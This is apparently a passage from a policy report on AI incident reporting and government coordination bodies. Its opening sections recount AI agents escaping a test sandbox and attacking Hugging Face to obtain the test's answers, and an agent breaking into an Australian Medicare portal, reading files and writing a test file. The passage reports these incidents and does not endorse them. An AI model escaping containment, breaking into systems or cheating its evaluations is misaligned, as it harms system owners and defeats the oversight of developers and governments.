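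OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff checked it once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. In OpenAI's defence, the inbox existed for reports of this kind, and the company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But this was more than an ordinary tip-off, because OpenAI's own agent had broken into a government system, and the company could have telephoned the country's cyber defenders.

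Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not.

The government was responsible for the last nine days. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low" and repeated the rating in its written submission to Gallagher. The rating was reasonable as a measure of the effect on patients. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese saying that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage". But the rating did not convey that an AI agent had broken into a government website on its own, possibly for the first time anywhere.

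The submission also told Gallagher there was no evidence that anyone had accessed, altered or deleted "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". OpenAI had said in its email that the model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The two statements are compatible if "data" means information about patients, but a minister reading quickly could conclude that the agent had not accessed anything.

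Nobody at Services Australia had told the AI Safety Institute. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office asked about this and suggested informing the institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the flaw, fixing it and looking for further intrusion. That was the right order for the repairs, but while his team worked, the institute could have started asking why the agent had behaved this way.

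Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. McDonald planned to ask the company to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. A few days of silence can protect a system that is still vulnerable, but McDonald had already taken the site offline. Such an agreement needs an end date, or it can become a way to spare both parties embarrassment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

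Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered a serious breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The agents had escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their offensive cyber skills and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

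The public heard first from the victim and then from the developer. It is less clear when governments found out. They could read both announcements, and Arnold and Llerena mention no earlier private warning. Writing that month, Arnold and Llerena listed how quickly OpenAI had alerted the affected parties among the unanswered questions.

The five-day gap between announcements was short compared with later delays. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more cases of agents breaking out, often weeks or months after the event and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI may have moved faster in July because Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI was under no such pressure to tell the Medicare site's operators, because they had noticed nothing.

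### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Ministers heard about the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) much sooner, because the department itself detected it, on the night of 26 November. The Prime Minister's office was answering questions about it the next day. On 28 November the DWP confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). The DWP kept paying benefits and pensions as normal.

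It has not been established whether AI was used in the cyber attack on the DWP. Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI tools from the attack's speed and nature, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. The government had not said who the attackers were or which tools or methods they used. The DWP had no evidence that customers' data was lost, but investigators were still checking.

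Burnham's account is plausible. The National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, in which models planned the steps of an attack and adapted when a step failed. But criminals have used ordinary automated programs for decades, so speed alone is weak evidence. If the attackers used a commercial model, its developer may have records that would settle the question.

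Whether AI helped someone find the weaknesses at the DWP may make little difference to the repairs. The centre found that the AI-assisted attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at low cost. Departments should fix those weaknesses in either case.

### Who must report what

President Joe Biden's executive order required companies to send safety-test reports to the Commerce Department, until Trump revoked it. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) notes that the White House AI Council discussed progress on the order at its first meeting, in January 2024, but that Commerce would not say which companies had to comply.

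Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) explains Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that help make decisions about people's jobs. A bill in Congress would create a federal duty to report incidents involving the most capable models, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

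| Scheme | Who receives the report | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | A "critical safety incident" |
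| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours | The same definition as California's |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill) | The Commerce Secretary, who must tell congressional leaders of the gravest cases within 48 hours | 7 days | Includes evading human oversight, theft of a model and dangerous cyber capabilities |
| The Super Intelligence Force's planned system | The federal government | None announced | "Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" |

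The Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Reports to the AI Office on the largest general-purpose models are due "without undue delay".

The state laws define incidents narrowly. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think the attack on Hugging Face arguably falls outside the definition, mainly because of the last condition. It is also unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish their task.

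The Medicare breach would probably fall outside it too. Nobody was hurt, and an agent that reads program files on a statistics site is not obviously a step towards catastrophe. The breach doesn't fit the European triggers well either. Australian officials thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken the country's law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC. The Australian government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026.

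If all these duties had applied to the breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, New York would have heard by 15 August, Commerce by 19 August and California by 27 August, all at least two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But none of the American schemes in the table requires anyone to tell Australia. That would take an agreement between governments. Article 78 of the European Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed one.

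Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports of unexpected or revealing events before anyone is harmed, including events inside laboratories. They would allow a short first notice, with details to follow once the developer has the incident under control. Such laws would produce more reports of little importance, so the receiving agency would need enough staff to find the serious ones.

### The reporting system planned in Washington

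The Super Intelligence Force's list of triggers is the broadest in the table. Its term "hacks" covers both the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the list comes from a White House summary of plans, and developers can't be sure what to send until the task force defines its terms.

The task force has been inconsistent about whether reporting is compulsory. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, later cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department as a reason to consider a mandatory rule. He said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

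By its 12 November meeting, the task force was emphasising incentives. Its officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. They also discussed how banks, energy companies and other essential services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December.

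Legal protection may well bring in more reports, because a company that expects a fine has reason to say as little as possible. But if the protection covers everyone, a developer that waits three months is as shielded from penalties as one that reports the same day. Agencies could limit it to companies that report within a few days of discovering an incident.

Emil Michael, who is designing the system, told the November meeting that he had made progress on national reporting standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force agreed dates with the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls should help them notice when a model enters a system without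 permission, which could shorten delays like the one that made up most of the Medicare case. The published milestones did not include a date for the reporting system.

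## Why committees stall when agencies do not cooperate

A coordination body can get warnings on time and still fail to act on them. Its members may never reach a decision, or the departments may not carry it out. The body may also lapse when the people who ran it move on and nobody takes over its work.

A stalled committee makes no decision that Parliament can ask ministers to defend. This is different from deciding to do nothing. If ministers discuss a worrying test result and conclude that the model should stay on sale, they have made a decision, perhaps a bad one, and Parliament can ask them to defend it.

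The harm a stall does depends on what happens by default. A new medicine cannot go on sale until a regulator approves it, so a stall keeps patients waiting. Under the American executive order of June 2026, a developer may release a covered frontier model even if officials object, so the model can come out before they reach agreement. A department that prefers the default can therefore get its way by prolonging the discussion.

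### Why agencies hold back

Agencies work under different laws, so a compromise that suits the committee may be unlawful for one of its members. An official who concedes a point that a statute has settled may lose in court if someone sues.

Separate budgets can discourage cooperation even when the law is clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing agency could spend £10 million on a project that would save hospitals and banks £40 million. The government as a whole would be £30 million better off. But if the agency gets only £2 million of the benefit, it loses £8 million and will probably spend the money on something else. The hospitals could pay for the project, but their budget is separate too, and they may not know the project is possible.

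Agencies also withhold information, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting a source or a company's trade secrets. But sharing an early finding gives other departments time to object to it and may reveal the agency's mistakes. If each agency waits for the others to share first, the committee will have little to discuss.

Definitions cause disputes because they determine who has to do the work. If "AI incident" means any unauthorised action by a model, the cyber agencies will receive thousands of reports, but they will receive almost none if it means physical harm. A department can therefore support incident reporting in principle and still spend months disputing the definition.

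Most committee members represent a department, and their promotions and their colleagues' jobs depend on it. They therefore check proposals first for harm to the department, which Scharpf calls negative coordination. An agency can also be left out of a plan without having refused anything. CAISI, for example, leads none of the tasks in the June 2026 order.

Agencies can fail to cooperate without anyone acting in bad faith, because officials who follow the law, protect their budgets and keep secrets are mostly doing their jobs.

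### Seventy clearances

*Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known account of how small disagreements add up. It examines a program in Oakland, California, where in 1966 the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration (EDA) promised about $23 million in public works meant to create some 3,000 jobs for unemployed people. Three years later, the EDA had spent only a small part of the money, and few of the jobs existed.

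The EDA's programme in Oakland failed even though almost everyone involved supported it. *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective article on Pressman and Wildavsky's book about the programme, quotes their conclusion that the causes of failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many organisations had to approve many steps and then keep to their agreements.

A clearance point is a step where a policy needs an organisation's consent to proceed. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances in the Oakland programme. If each of n clearances succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability p to the power of n.

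| Chance of each clearance | All of 14 succeed | All of 70 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 49% | 3% |
| 99% | 87% | 49% |

A programme whose participants agree 95% of the time has a worse than even chance of getting through 14 clearances and about a 3% chance of getting through 70. This result is known as a paradox because governments do build roads and pay pensions.

The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied that real clearances affect one another and can be retried. An official who is refused can come back with a better offer. If every organisation gets two chances to agree, with a 95% probability of agreeing each time, only 0.25% of clearances fail both times. The probability that all 70 succeed rises from 3% to 84%.

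Organisations also influence each other. Suppose each of the ten most important ones has a 95% chance of agreeing, and their agreement raises the chance of each of the other 60 clearances to 99.5%. The programme then succeeds about 44% of the time. Officials can also group the 70 clearances into ten packages. If each package has a 95% chance of approval, the overall probability is 60%.

Bowen's tactics have drawbacks that these calculations leave out. A department that refused because the law forbids the proposal will refuse again, so a second attempt does not have another 95% chance of success. A package can fail because of a single item in it. Influence can also work against a proposal, when one powerful opponent emboldens others to object.

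Overcoming refusals also takes time. If each of 70 clearances has a 95% chance of approval, an official should expect between three and four refusals. If each refusal takes two months to resolve and they come one after another, the programme loses about seven months. The Oakland project could have survived that delay, but seven months is a long time in frontier AI.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the original model and found that its result depends on its assumptions and that its probabilities have no empirical basis. Nobody had measured whether agencies agree 95% of the time, so the model is no use for forecasting whether a particular committee will succeed. It does show that removing clearances can help more than winning over one reluctant official, provided the removed clearances were not protecting anyone.

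### The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee

In the mid-1980s, American companies wanted to use genetically modified microbes outdoors, for example to help crops grow, but no single law covered such uses. The White House first proposed a Biotechnology Science Board inside the health department. According to Pink Sheet's *Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee Established*, critics complained that the board would rival an existing committee at the National Institutes of Health and might look biased towards the health department.

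In November 1985 the White House instead created the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee under its science office, OSTP. Its members came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the health and agriculture departments and the National Science Foundation. *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* (Hoffmann, 1989) notes that the committee lacked the supervisory and reviewing powers planned for the board and could only advise.

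The committee began well. By June 1986 its members had agreed to define "intergeneric" organisms as those that combine genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). The EPA announced that it would treat intergeneric microbes as new substances, so the Toxic Substances Control Act would require companies to notify the agency before manufacturing them.

The EPA then wrote a regulation around the committee's own definition and sent it to the president's budget office in May 1988. According to *Biotechnology* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the committee objected that requiring notice of every intergeneric microbe would cover more products than the danger justified.

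The EPA replied that the Act requires notice of any new substance, dangerous or not, and that it would find the dangerous ones by screening the notices. Its officials also doubted that anyone could predict which combinations of traits would be risky. The committee wanted a rule based on risk but did not specify how the EPA should write one. After a second draft met the same objection, the EPA's head withdrew the proposal in February 1989 and asked for public comments, which were mixed.

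A working group presented the committee with four options that November. The members could not agree on any of them, so the chairman sent the options paper to OSTP, and the committee disbanded about a month later. GAO took much of this account from EPA officials, who had reason to present their agency as the consistent party, but OSTP and the budget office generally agreed with GAO's facts.

OSTP passed the dispute to the Council on Competitiveness, a group of senior officials that was chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle and charged with reducing the burden of regulation. In July 1990 the government published a new definition, and the EPA rewrote its rule to match. In February 1992 the government issued final principles with no definition. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Loosens Controls on Biotech Industry* reports that the council called the policy "scientifically sound" and based on risk.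 EPA officials told GAO they did not know whether their latest draft would satisfy the council.

The council also refused to let GAO interview its staff or see its documents, according to GAO's *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992). The auditors got most of the documents elsewhere, but they could not judge whether the EPA's draft had a chance of being issued. The EPA did not issue a regulation until 1997, thirteen years after it started work on one.

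Oversight continued during the stall. Hoffmann reports that by May 1988 the EPA had received 16 notices of biotechnology products, asked for more information on all those it reviewed, and refused none. It relied on companies to comply voluntarily with much of the rest of its policy. Industry groups complained that uncertainty about the final rule was discouraging investment, so the stall was also hurting some companies that might have wanted less regulation.

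Competing definitions and separate statutory duties explain this case better than stubbornness. The EPA cooperated when it built its rule on the shared definition, and it could not simply replace the Act's test of newness with the committee's test of risk. A body with the power to settle the argument might have ended it in 1988, but perhaps by telling the EPA to drop the rule, which some people would not consider a success.

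The committee's position was also insecure. About two years after it was created, William Graham, the president's science adviser, said it had been suspended. He wanted a group more directly under his control, Baskin reports in *Graham Shakes Up U.S. Biotech Panel*. The committee revived, but Graham set up a 24-member life sciences committee alongside it, according to The Scientist's *White House Forms Life Sciences Panel*.

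Mervis reports in *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* that critics accused the biotechnology committee of taking over other agencies' authority and hiding its work from the public. In December 1989, when the committee was already disbanding, ACUS, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, urged the president to make coordination of biotechnology a high priority. It wanted the committee to concentrate on gathering facts and sharing information, and the budget office to set uniform policy.

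### The White House Office of Homeland Security

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush created the Office of Homeland Security by Executive Order 13228 of 8 October 2001. Its head, former Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge, was responsible for writing a national strategy against terrorism and coordinating the agencies that would carry it out.

The order directed the agencies to help Ridge but left their legal authorities unchanged. He could advise them on their budgets and tell the president's budget director how much money he thought they needed, but he could not block a request he considered inadequate.

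Ridge wanted to combine the agencies that guarded the border. The Customs Service belonged to the Treasury, the Border Patrol to the Justice Department and the Coast Guard to the Transportation Department. Each department stood to lose staff and money, and their resistance stalled the plan that winter. Ridge had an office near the president and worked on a subject that everyone in Washington considered important, but department heads could still take their objections directly to Bush.

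Ridge also declined to testify formally before Congress because he was a presidential adviser and not the head of a department. This annoyed the legislators who controlled the agencies' budgets and whose support he would need for any merger.

In June 2002 Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security. A few White House aides had prepared the plan in secret, so the departments had little chance to stop it. Congress passed the law in November, and the new department absorbed 22 agencies, including the three that guarded the border. Its secretary could give orders to agencies that Ridge had only been able to ask for help.

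This is the clearest case of members defending their departments. It is also evidence that a leader's interest is not enough, because Bush was interested. But the office had existed for only eight months when he proposed replacing it, and it might have achieved more with time. Some members of Congress had been calling for a department from the beginning, so Bush may have been responding to them as much as to the office's difficulties.

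Merging agencies is a drastic way to end a stall. When the Department of Homeland Security was created, the FBI and the CIA stayed outside it, so someone still had to coordinate intelligence sharing. The merged agencies had to combine their computer systems, pay scales and habits while guarding the border.

### The Biodefense Steering Committee

In September 2018 the Trump administration published a strategy covering natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. A presidential memorandum created the Biodefense Steering Committee to carry it out, with the health secretary as chair. The committee had eight member departments and agencies, including Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security and the EPA. A Biodefense Coordination Team did the staff work.

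The agencies first had to list their biodefence activities so that the team could find gaps and duplication. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), based on interviews with officials from all eight agencies, found no documented method for analysing this information. The team also had no guidance on how to count the contributions of states, hospitals and companies, though they hold much of the country's capacity.

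Officials were also unsure who would make decisions, especially about moving resources between agencies. The health department pointed to existing procedures for interagency decisions, but GAO found that these did not specify who would make or enforce joint decisions. If the list had shown that the country had too many anthrax exercises, funded by one department, and too few disease laboratories, funded by another, the committee would not have known who could shift resources from one to the other.

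The agencies supplied information, and by January 2020 the Treasury, Labor and Energy secretaries had accepted invitations to join. But according to GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), the audit's summary page, many agencies told the health department in 2019 and 2020 that they had too few staff to support the team's work. The department did not state in its own budget requests what the other members would need. The agencies were cooperating, but not enough for the team to do its job, and an outsider could easily mistake their shortage of staff for reluctance.

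GAO published the audit on 19 February 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading. The health department accepted all four of its recommendations. That August, the coordination team adopted a written procedure for members to propose priorities, discuss them and take a weighted vote. Charters set out each group's role, up to the committee of secretaries, which reviewed and approved the results. This was real progress on the most important recommendation, but it came nearly two years after the strategy, and Trump had given the pandemic response to a separate White House task force.

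GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found that agencies held 74 joint exercises for biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 but did not routinely work together to find out why the same problems kept appearing. GAO made the same four recommendations to each of four departments and asked them to work through the steering committee.

President Joe Biden's administration dropped the committee and its team in October 2022, when it issued a new strategy that put the White House in charge. GAO closed all 16 recommendations, and the other three from 2020, because no other body had taken over the responsibilities. Closing a recommendation for this reason does not mean that anyone has fixed the problem.

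The change may have been reasonable. A health secretary has little power over the defence budget, while the White House can at least take a budget dispute to the president. The health department said the new procedure would need fewer resources and drew on the team's experience. But GAO's proposal for regular joint reviews of exercise results depended on the coordination team and lapsed when the team ended.

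GAO has strong evidence of how the committee was set up but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because the first audit covered only the committee's early work. The auditors could not interview the National Security Council's experts, who might have explained how the White House expected to settle disputes over money.

### Britain's subcommittee on threats and resilience

Britain's National Security Council once had a subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, where ministers from different departments could discuss preparations for emergencies, including a pandemic. It stopped meeting well before Covid-19, and the government removed it from its committee structure in 2019.

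The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), starts from the principle that the state should prepare for a lethal disease as thoroughly as for a hostile force. The subcommittee's work towards this depended partly on how much attention it received. In the inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023), a witness described the wider emergency system as "pulled out of shape" by a serious terrorist incident in 2017, planning for Brexit and later crises. The system was good at short responses, but the witness thought it also needed to be able to sustain a long one and to prevent emergencies.

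Pandemic planning was delayed without any department having to refuse anything. Brexit and a pandemic both needed a great deal of planning, but Brexit was more urgent because it had a set date, so officials who would otherwise have prepared for a pandemic worked on Brexit instead. Nobody called the meeting at which a minister could have asked about the delay.

The subcommittee had the binding authority that Ridge lacked, because collective responsibility would have bound ministers to its decisions. That authority did not protect it from lapsing. It does not protect Burnham's AI committee either, since no statute requires that committee to meet.

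A subcommittee that kept meeting might still have left Britain little better prepared, because the advice and policy documents given to ministers were flawed. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, ministers did not receive a broad enough range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge what they got. Advisers lacked the freedom to disagree, and groupthink often undermined their advice. Policy documents were outdated, full of jargon and liable to cause long delays.

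### The drug-policy office and the Pentagon's budget

The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy has more influence over agency budgets. Congress created it in 1988 to set strategy for the dozens of agencies that fight the drug trade or treat addiction. Its director, often called the drug czar, does not run those agencies. But they must show the director their drug budgets before the president's budget goes to Congress, and the director can refuse to certify a budget as adequate.

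In November 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, used this power against the Defense Department, the largest in the government. The department had requested about $809 million for anti-drug work in the 1999 financial year. McCaffrey, a retired general, refused to certify the request and asked the department to add $141 million, mainly for operations in Latin America and the Caribbean and for the National Guard. Defense Secretary William Cohen objected because the money would have to come from other military programmes.

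The two sides settled on roughly half of the increase. McCaffrey had moved tens of millions of dollars between agencies, which the Biodefense Steering Committee did not know how to do, by making the dispute visible when the president had to settle the budget anyway. Bush's order had also let Ridge state his preferred figure, but Ridge could not refuse to certify an agency's budget.

After a refusal, the law now requires the director to write down the funding and programmes that would make the department's request adequate, and the department must include them in its submission to the president's budget office. The budget office and the president can still cut them, and Congress decides what to spend. The power therefore guarantees the director a hearing, which the department can no longer prevent by ignoring the director's proposals.

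Directors have rarely refused certification. The threat alone may get departments to negotiate early, or directors may avoid a public fight they might lose, and outsiders cannot tell which. The extra money also does not show that drug policy improved, because a coordinator can win a budget dispute and then spend the money badly.

The power applies only to budget requests, so it would also have done little for the biotechnology committee, whose members disagreed about the meaning of "new". Nor would it stop a department that submits an adequate budget from hiding a test result.

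### Rival explanations

Agencies' failure to cooperate is only one explanation for these stalls. The leader may have lost interest, or the body may have had a mandate that even willing agencies could not have carried out.

| Body | Form of the stall | Best-supported cause | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee | No decision on the scope of the EPA's rule | Rival definitions, rooted in different legal duties | Senior officials preferred less regulation |
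| Office of Homeland Security | No decision on merging the border agencies | Departments protecting their staff and budgets | Too little time |
| Biodefense Steering Committee | Slow agreement on how to decide, then lapse | Separate budgets and too few staff | A mandate that did not say who could move resources |
| British subcommittee on threats and resilience | Lapse | Ministers and officials had turned to other crises | Poor advice, which meetings might not have improved |

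Weak political interest explains the British case well and the biotechnology committee fairly well, since the president's own science adviser suspended that committee. It explains the Office of Homeland Security poorly. Interest is also hard to measure, and inferring a leader's lack of interest from a committee's failure would make the explanation fit every failure and impossible to disprove. Better evidence would be how often the leader attended meetings or how long disputes waited for an answer.

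In the American cases, a weak mandate is the more serious rival explanation for why committees stalled. Agencies may have withheld cooperation because nobody had the power to require it. The Pentagon's dealings with the drug-policy office support this view, because the Pentagon negotiated once the law gave it a reason to. But a weak mandate often reflects earlier resistance. Critics objected to a stronger biotechnology board before the White House settled for a committee that could only advise.

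The three causes can also reinforce each other, so a failure may have no single cause. For example, a leader with little interest in a body gives it a weak mandate, and agencies notice and send junior staff who can't commit them to anything.

### What failed cases cannot prove

All four stalled bodies had members with separate budgets, and the American ones also had members with separate legal duties. This is weak evidence that separate budgets cause stalling, because nearly all coordination bodies have these features, including the successful ones. If 90% of committees had members with separate budgets and this had no effect on stalling, four stalled committees chosen at random would still all have this feature about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

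The EPA and the road-safety agency agreed on joint car standards in 2009 despite having different statutes and budgets, so such differences evidently make agreement harder without preventing it. The two agencies had two advantages that the biotechnology committee lacked: a president who wanted the rules and carmakers who wanted a single set of requirements.

The records are also biased towards failure. Auditors look for problems, public inquiries follow disasters, and journalists are more likely to write about a committee whose members are fighting. A committee that settles a dispute in an afternoon may leave only a line in the minutes, and in Britain the public cannot read those minutes.

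A fairer test would include every coordination body that a government created over some period, with each body's powers, staff and budget recorded before its results were known. Five years later, researchers could check which bodies had reached decisions and whether departments had carried them out. They would have to judge the quality of the decisions separately, because a committee can avoid stalling by quickly agreeing on useless decisions.

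## How a body for frontier AI could be designed

Governments could try to avoid stalled committees by giving the whole job to one regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of twelve MPs and peers, recommended this for Britain in September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year.

### The argument for a single regulator

The reasoning appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and in a shorter statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It has four premises:

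1. British law applies to AI mainly when somebody uses it, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the developer.
2. No regulator can test a model before release or prevent the release. AISI sees models only because developers agree to show them.
3. Many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but nobody coordinates them, so some harms fall between them.
4. One body with statutory powers would close these gaps better than the existing regulators could.

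The new body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, keep dangerous systems off the market and punish companies that break its codes of practice, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It could also order remedies for people who cannot afford to go to court.

The committee is mostly right about the gaps. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI. But the regulators warned the committee that legal powers alone would not be enough, and the article identifies a need for more money and closer cooperation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators may say this partly to protect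 their own authority. Still, the gaps show only that somebody needs new powers, and Parliament could give them to existing regulators, so the argument depends on the fourth premise.

The committee's own plan would also split responsibilities between bodies. The committee wants a law requiring developers of powerful models to submit them to AISI for testing, but the new regulator would also test AI systems. The two bodies would have to agree on who tests what and whose result counts if they disagree.

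Opponents of a single regulator argue that it would lose expertise in particular sectors. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, said in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that existing regulators should apply a set of common principles, balanced against their duties to promote growth and innovation. *AI & Human Rights*, a briefing from the law firm Brabners (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026), warns that a central body might not understand how AI use differs between sectors such as healthcare and legal services, and might impose the same rules on both.

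This objection is strong for many of the harms the committee heard about, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline. Someone who knows prisons will probably judge the profiling software better than a general AI inspector would. But the objection is weaker for a frontier model before release, because the model does not belong to a sector yet. A hospital, a bank and a school may all end up using it, and testing whether it can write malware takes the same skills in each case.

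Ludlam and colleagues also point out that an AI Act would take time to draft and implement. The UK government, for example, promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, and more than two years later there was no bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Such delays are a reason to set up interim arrangements rather than wait longer.

A third objection is that a body able to stop any model would have too much power. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, warns that a government could use safety powers against a company whose models produce content it dislikes. The paper calls for a clear threshold for government action and for a judge to hear the government's case for any shutdown. As an example, it cites a draft law from Anthropic that defines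 a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

A judge would help, but the threshold is less objective before a release than after a disaster, when officials can count the injured. Before a release, they have to predict whether the model will contribute to 50 injuries, and a government that wants to punish a company could choose a pessimistic prediction.

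### Narrower regulators

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, argues for a lighter approach in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation Now*, with one bill that covers the whole economy. The bill would set up an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks to the system as a whole. This would keep the regulators' sector expertise, but the authority would be another coordination body, with many of the same difficulties.

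The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator with real power over a narrower remit. Its *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no guaranteed access to models and no power to halt a deployment. Under the proposal, as described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

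This is probably the better of the two parliamentary designs for frontier AI. It keeps AISI out of enforcement and leaves the choice between competing values to people whom voters can remove. Its weakness is that the regulator can act only as fast as AISI supplies the evidence and ministers set the limits.

Even some developers now accept that governments should have the power to block models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on 30 November that includes independent safety tests and government authority to stop models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The rules would apply to both Anthropic and its rivals, though Anthropic says it already does much of what he proposes. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development was not enough and called for a ban on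 AI "too powerful for humans to control". The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants to prohibit such systems. Someone would still have to decide which models a ban covers, and they would need good tests to do so.

Governments that create a regulator for AI developers would still need to coordinate departments, because the regulator would not repair hospital networks, run police investigations or decide which models the army buys. Two American committees show how a coordination body can have legal powers of its own.

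### The Committee on Foreign Investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether foreign investments in American businesses threaten national security. When President Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975, it could do little more than study foreign investment. In 1988, Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers. It wrote the committee into law in 2007 and broadened its authority in 2018. The Super Intelligence Force could develop in the same way, but it would have to do so much faster.

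The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS. The other full members are the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and two White House offices. A full case goes through these steps:

1. The companies file a notice. The Treasury chooses another member with relevant knowledge to lead the case with it, such as the Defense Department for a maker of missile parts.
2. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to assess the threat. The law gives the Director no vote and no policy role on the committee beyond this analysis.
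3. The committee has 45 days to review the deal. It considers the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the business and the consequences if the buyer exploited it.
4. If concerns remain, the committee has another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It often negotiates conditions, such as keeping the foreign owner away from customers' data, and the lead agency checks that the companies respect them.
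5. If the committee wants to block the deal or cannot agree, the president has 15 days to decide.

The whole process can take 120 days. The committee can suspend a deal while reviewing it, so the companies cannot complete the takeover before the committee decides.

The three-part assessment would suit frontier AI well because each contributor could cover what it knows best. Testers could estimate what a model lets an attacker do, cyber agencies could assess how vulnerable hospitals and banks are, and the departments responsible for hospitals and banks could describe the consequences of an attack. A minister could then see which part of the assessment the other contributors disputed.

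The limit on the Director of National Intelligence's role is also worth copying, because an analyst who has argued for a policy may be tempted to find threats that justify it. The Super Intelligence Force instead makes the Director its chair.

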